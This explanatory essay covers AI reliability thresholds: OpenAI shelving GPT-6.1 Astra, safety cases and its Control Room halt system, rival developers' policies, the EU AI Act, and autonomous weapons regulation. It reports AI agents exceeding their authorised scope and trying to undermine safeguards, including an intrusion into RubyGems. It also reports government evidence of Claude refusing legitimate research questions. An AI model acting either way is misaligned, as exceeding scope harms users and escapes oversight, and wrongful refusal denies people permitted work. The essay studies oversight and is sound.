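This is an acceptance threshold in that work can't continue until someone has approved the safety case. But OpenAI sets the blocking thresholds, and the reviewers are its own managers, some of whom are also responsible for the training. The guidelines cover only training, so they would not have settled whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

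One reason is that a safety case applies only to a stated use, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls "a given context". A training run in a closed environment has such a context, but a public release doesn't, because one customer may use the model to edit a spreadsheet and another to manage a hospital's servers.

By November OpenAI had made part of its proposal compulsory. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job that uses a model as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. A system called Control Room checks whether each job is authorised, and refuses all requests if it breaks down. This stops researchers from skipping the approval, but it can't detect whether the managers approved a weak safety case.

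Mowshowitz thinks even the full guidelines would be inadequate for a sufficiently advanced model. He would count any attempt to break the rules as an incident, even when the safeguards stop it. Counting attempts would also reveal a problem sooner, because they should be more common than successful escapes.

### What other developers have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known alternative. Under the version quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a model that reaches a set level of capability needs stronger safeguards. In 2025 one such level was the ability to automate much of AI research. If a model reached that level, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

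Anthropic didn't set a maximum rate of unauthorised actions either. Its rule depended first on what a model could do, so a weaker model that often exceeded its scope would not have triggered it. OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, which is closer to a test of reliability.

Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. A company can lower its own threshold at any time, whereas a reactor operator can't change the pass mark of the licensing exam.

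xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did publish a number. Its risk framework of August 2025 required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Outsiders can check such a rule, but a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. Publishing a threshold doesn't make it demanding.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be reliable but sets no numerical threshold. Article 15 says they must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan.

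Article 15 of the Act applies when someone builds a high-risk system with a general-purpose model such as GPT-6.1 Astra. The model itself falls under a separate part of the Act, so Article 15 would not have decided whether OpenAI could release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also the company's own account of its process, in this case how it assesses severe risks under the European rules for such models and under a Californian law.

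Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 15 leaves out. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them, and the draft prEN 18229-2 covers accuracy and robustness. Once the EU has officially listed such a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

The standards have taken longer than planned, and the EU has postponed the duties they support. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 requires most high-risk systems to comply from 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

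Even then, most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will assess the systems themselves. The Act requires assessment by an outside body mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

### Should the law set a number?

A single number would be hard to justify for everything Article 15 covers, because an error rate that is tolerable in software that sorts job applications could be disastrous in a medical device.

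A limit on unauthorised actions would also mean little without a specified test. Suppose an agent exceeds its scope in 5% of tasks that it can't complete legitimately, and only one ordinary task in 1,000 is of that kind. Its rate in ordinary work is then

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000. The same agent would fail a 1% limit on a test made up of impossible tasks and pass it easily on a sample of office work. Even the lower rate would mean 50 unauthorised actions a day if customers gave it a million tasks. OpenAI acknowledges, in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, that finding no failures in testing doesn't establish reliability in every setting.

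But a word like "appropriate" makes it hard to say when a system has failed. A developer can look at the results first and then decide they are good enough. Utah avoided this with its second prescription company by setting the pass marks in advance.

A sensible compromise would be a law requiring developers to choose a test, a pass mark and a number of runs before testing starts, and to publish all three with the result. Standards bodies could later set the pass mark and number of runs for particular uses. A developer could still choose an easy test, but anyone could see that it had.

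### Can a developer certify its own model?

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that a company can hold itself to a standard. It gave up a planned launch just before its annual developer conference, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had the stronger model at the time. But the loss was limited, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and a replacement followed within weeks. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the summer's incidents, so the decision is weaker evidence of what it would do when few people are watching.

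OpenAI's record with its other rules is mixed. In August it said staff were expected to pause a training run if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. If the rule applied to that alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. Control Room can now halt a job within 35 seconds, but only after a person or a monitoring system triggers the halt.

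OpenAI has also acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after others reported them, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). It has since begun publishing accounts of misbehaviour, but says they do not show how often it happens. To estimate a rate, outsiders would also need to know how many tasks the models had carried out.

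A developer's own tests can still be good evidence. The maker of the eye test IDx-DR paid for its own trial, and aircraft manufacturers do much of their own testing. In both cases, the company can't sell the product unless a regulator finds the evidence sufficient. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI could have lowered its standard without anyone outside the company knowing. Its decision is therefore more like a guide-dog school rejecting one of its own dogs than an outside body accrediting a mine-detection rat.

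OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside research groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz describes the agreements, signed on 16 November, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking, among other things, whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine its safeguards. They will have access to unreleased models and training data and will publish two reports.

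OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent proof. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. The groups can make a bad decision much harder to hide, but their job is to assess and report, so OpenAI still decides what to release.

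On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before their models crossed an agreed level of capability, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It argues that common rules would let a company be cautious without falling behind its rivals.

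InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies. Perplexity could at most indicate when a model needs stronger safeguards, because a model can predict text very well and still exceed its instructions.

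OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. That could stop each company from setting its own standards, but it wouldn't make the standards independent of the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that a government could run the assessments itself, which might be faster and more independent than building up private assessors, since there are only about five leading developers.

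The institute was commenting on an AI developer's blueprint for regulation, which includes liability for severe harm. The institute notes that liability would give the blueprint's other obligations consequences, but the blueprint states it only as a principle and leaves others to develop a workable standard. Courts would also need evidence to apply that standard. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about testing makes it hard to verify a company's safety claims and to establish who is liable. If GPT-6.2 Astra exceeded its authority and caused serious damage, a court would want to know whether it had met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed, and OpenAI would have to disclose that standard.

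## Autonomous weapons and the demand for predictability

Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Israeli Harpy drone, which searches for enemy radars and destroys them, has arguably done this since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Newer weapons reportedly use AI to choose their targets. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed one, a drone called the V2U, in February 2025.

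An autonomous weapon that exceeds its scope may kill civilians, which is worse than an AI agent exceeding its scope on a computer and deleting a database. Even so, the main proposals for regulating these weapons specify what the user must be able to predict and what a person must decide, without setting a maximum error rate.

### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommended new binding rules on autonomous weapons in May 2021. Its *Autonomous weapons* says states should rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The main reason is that such weapons may strike indiscriminately, and the laws of war require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. The rule would cover both a weapon's design and its use, so the same drone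 could be acceptable over open sea and forbidden over a town.

ICRC (2026) says that the user of any autonomous weapon can't determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where, because its sensors trigger the attack when something matches a general target profile. The ICRC still wants states to regulate most autonomous weapons rather than ban them, so this uncertainty alone can't be enough to put a weapon under its proposed ban on unpredictable ones. But it gives no number or test for deciding which weapons are "sufficiently" predictable to avoid that ban.

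For weapons that remain legal, the ICRC recommends limits on the types of target, on the area, duration and scale of an attack, and on use where civilians are present. A person should also be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. These limits can do a lot even if the weapon's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a group of drones encounters one civilian vehicle per square kilometre per hour and mistakes 1% of them for tanks. If the drones search one square kilometre for 20 minutes, the expected number of wrongful attacks is

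1 × 1/3 × 0.01 = 0.0033

or about one in every 300 missions. If they search 100 square kilometres for six hours and carry enough weapons, they will make about six wrongful attacks on every mission.

### A weapon can work properly and still be unpredictable

Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, asks what it means for military AI to be predictable and what level of predictability a given use requires. It helps to separate three problems, which a radar-hunting drone could have in any combination:

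- Technical failure: the drone performs worse than it did in tests, for example by mistaking a weather radar for a military one.
- Unpredictable operation: the drone works as designed, but its users don't know which radar it will find or what route it will take.
- Unpredictable outcomes: the users know which radar the drone will hit, but not that a family is sheltering beside it.

Repeated trials mainly help with technical failure. A smaller search area makes the drone's operation easier to predict, but predicting the outcome takes up-to-date information about the place it attacks. The outcome can be unpredictable even when the technology is reliable. For example, an old-fashioned landmine's trigger may work almost every time, but nobody knows who will step on it.

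AI makes technical failures harder to foresee as well. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons may misidentify targets in unfamiliar conditions. If nobody can explain why a neural network classified one truck as a target, it's hard to predict which other trucks it will attack. Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating between targets if its result can't be explained. Good test results would be some evidence that it can, but only for conditions like those tested.

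### What American policy requires

The US Department of Defense's policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Breaking Defense (2023) reported that when the department reissued the directive that year, an official said it didn't prohibit any particular weapon.

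"Appropriate" has no agreed definition. Just Security notes that American diplomats called the wording deliberately vague in 2016, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. The wording doesn't require constant control, so a commander may exercise the judgment when launching the weapon.

That judgment can go out of date while the weapon is in the air. In Just Security's example, a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It's unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A drone that does so may be following its instructions, but the commander never considered the places where the tanks are now hiding.

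The directive also requires tests to show that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use practical countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the department can waive this review in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the department to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent.

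"Functions as anticipated" is close to what the ICRC means by predictable, and it also includes no numerical threshold. The department decides how it anticipates the weapon will function and whether the weapon has functioned that way.

In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials working on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the product in use. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the uncertainty about monitoring is still worrying, because monitoring is essential when opponents adapt.

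President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026. The department hadn't released the update by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

### Why adaptive opponents undermine a failure rate

A failure rate from trials is an average over the conditions in those trials. The overall rate is

(share of targets in condition 1 × failure rate in condition 1) + (share in condition 2 × failure rate in condition 2) + …

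The testers choose the shares during trials, but in war the enemy can change them. Suppose a drone has these results against tanks:

| Condition | Share of trials | Tanks missed | Share of tanks once the enemy adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 95% | 1% | 10% |
| Partly covered | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| Under heat-blocking sheets | 1% | 90% | 70% |

The drone misses about 2% of tanks in the trials and 65% after the enemy has bought more sheets, although the drone hasn't changed. A longer trial would only have measured the 2% more precisely.

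A drone that overlooks a tank does not kill a civilian by that error. But an enemy could carry troops in vehicles that the drone ignores, or place decoys near homes so that the drone attacks there.

An enemy can also use repeated trials to find a drone's weaknesses. Suppose one disguise in 100 would fool the drone. An enemy who tries 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.99^300), and it will then work against every drone with the same software. Human soldiers fall for tricks too, but not all for the same one, and they can warn each other the same day. Fixing the drones may require a software update, so the army has to choose between using drones with a known weakness and using updated ones that have had too little testing.

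The best available test is to have a team try to beat the weapon, as undercover officials did with airport screeners. If the team fails 30 times in a row, its chance of success is probably below about 10% per attempt. That result is weak evidence of how well an enemy would do after capturing one of the drones and experimenting on it for months.

### Should a weapon that is more accurate than soldiers be legal?

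Some people would judge these weapons against human soldiers, as regulators judge driverless cars against human drivers. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, partly because a machine doesn't act out of fear or revenge and doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack civilians in five of every 1,000 engagements, and a weapon does so in two. Refusing to use the weapon would then mean three more wrongful attacks per 1,000 engagements, and probably more dead soldiers.

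This argument would be strong if those figures were right, but they are much harder to obtain than crash rates, because armies at war often can't tell whom they have hit. The weapon's own figure would come largely from trials, and the enemy could make that figure obsolete within weeks.

The number of attacks matters too. If one operator can launch 100 drones, an army may attack far more often. At two wrongful attacks per 1,000, 10,000 drone attacks would include 20 wrongful ones, compared with five in 1,000 attacks by soldiers. A defender of the weapon could fairly answer that this is an objection to more fighting rather than to greater accuracy, but a government deciding whether to permit a cheap weapon should consider how armies will use it. A shared software fault could also cause many wrongful attacks in one night, before anyone noticed the first.

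Responsibility is a more fundamental objection. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it might not be fair to hold anyone responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the UN's expert talks on these weapons, told Reuters that some see gaps in the law because it places obligations on states and individuals, not machines (ThePrint carried the report). The usual reply is that the commander who launches the weapon is responsible, as with artillery. That reply works if the commander could have foreseen roughly what the weapon would do. Otherwise, a court must either punish someone for an accident they couldn't have foreseen or punish nobody. Greater accuracy makes such cases rarer but doesn't resolve them, so there is good reason to require predictability too.

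People's mistakes are also more familiar. Officers know that frightened soldiers at a checkpoint may fire on a car that doesn't stop, so they can put up signs and barriers. It's harder to guard against a network that attacks something no soldier would have mistaken for a target, even if this happens less often.

The case for autonomous weapons is strongest where their users can limit the consequences, such as when a ship has seconds to shoot down incoming missiles over open sea. It is much weaker for a drone that searches a town for people with guns.

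### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic and its customer, the US Department of Defense, went to court in a dispute that was partly about reliability. The department wanted access to Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the most advanced AI models weren't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he didn't rule out such weapons permanently.

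In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The department's own concern about reliability was that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation and cost lives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government gave evidence of Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic later resolved the refusals that the court cited, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

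Anthropic feared that a weapon would attack when it shouldn't, while the department feared that a model would wrongly refuse. As with guide dogs, a useful test would measure both kinds of error.

Neither side appears to have named a threshold. Anthropic could have said what rate of wrongful attacks would be low enough, and under what conditions, and the department could have said how many refusals in 1,000 lawful orders it would tolerate. Without such figures, no test result could have settled the argument.

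The courts didn't settle the question either. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one of the designations, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That court asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, so it didn't need to determine how often Claude refuses or how many of its refusals are mistaken. It also relied on Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break the company's terms of use, a problem that would remain even if the model were perfectly obedient.

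Anthropic has challenged the September ruling, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November. The department says it has stopped using the company's products.

Keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee careful judgment. IANS cites a Washington Post report that the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would have less than a minute and a half for each, while 50 people would have over an hour. A rule that a human must approve each target therefore does little to ensure careful review unless it also sets a minimum review time or number of reviewers.

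### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a text that could become the basis for a treaty on autonomous weapons. IANS reports that the United States and Russia insisted on removing the requirement that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable". They also removed a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) adds that references to explainability and traceability disappeared. The text still says that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that can't comply.

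The American position is awkward because the country's own directive requires weapons to function as anticipated. The United States and Russia argue that existing law is sufficient, so they may have objected to a new international obligation more than to predictability itself. Without a definition or a test, a government could have called almost any weapon reliable, so the deleted words would have had limited force. But they would have given other countries grounds to ask for evidence.

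The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

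Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted that the conference hadn't agreed to start negotiating a treaty, and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. It noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. Those states could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which the United States and Russia never joined.
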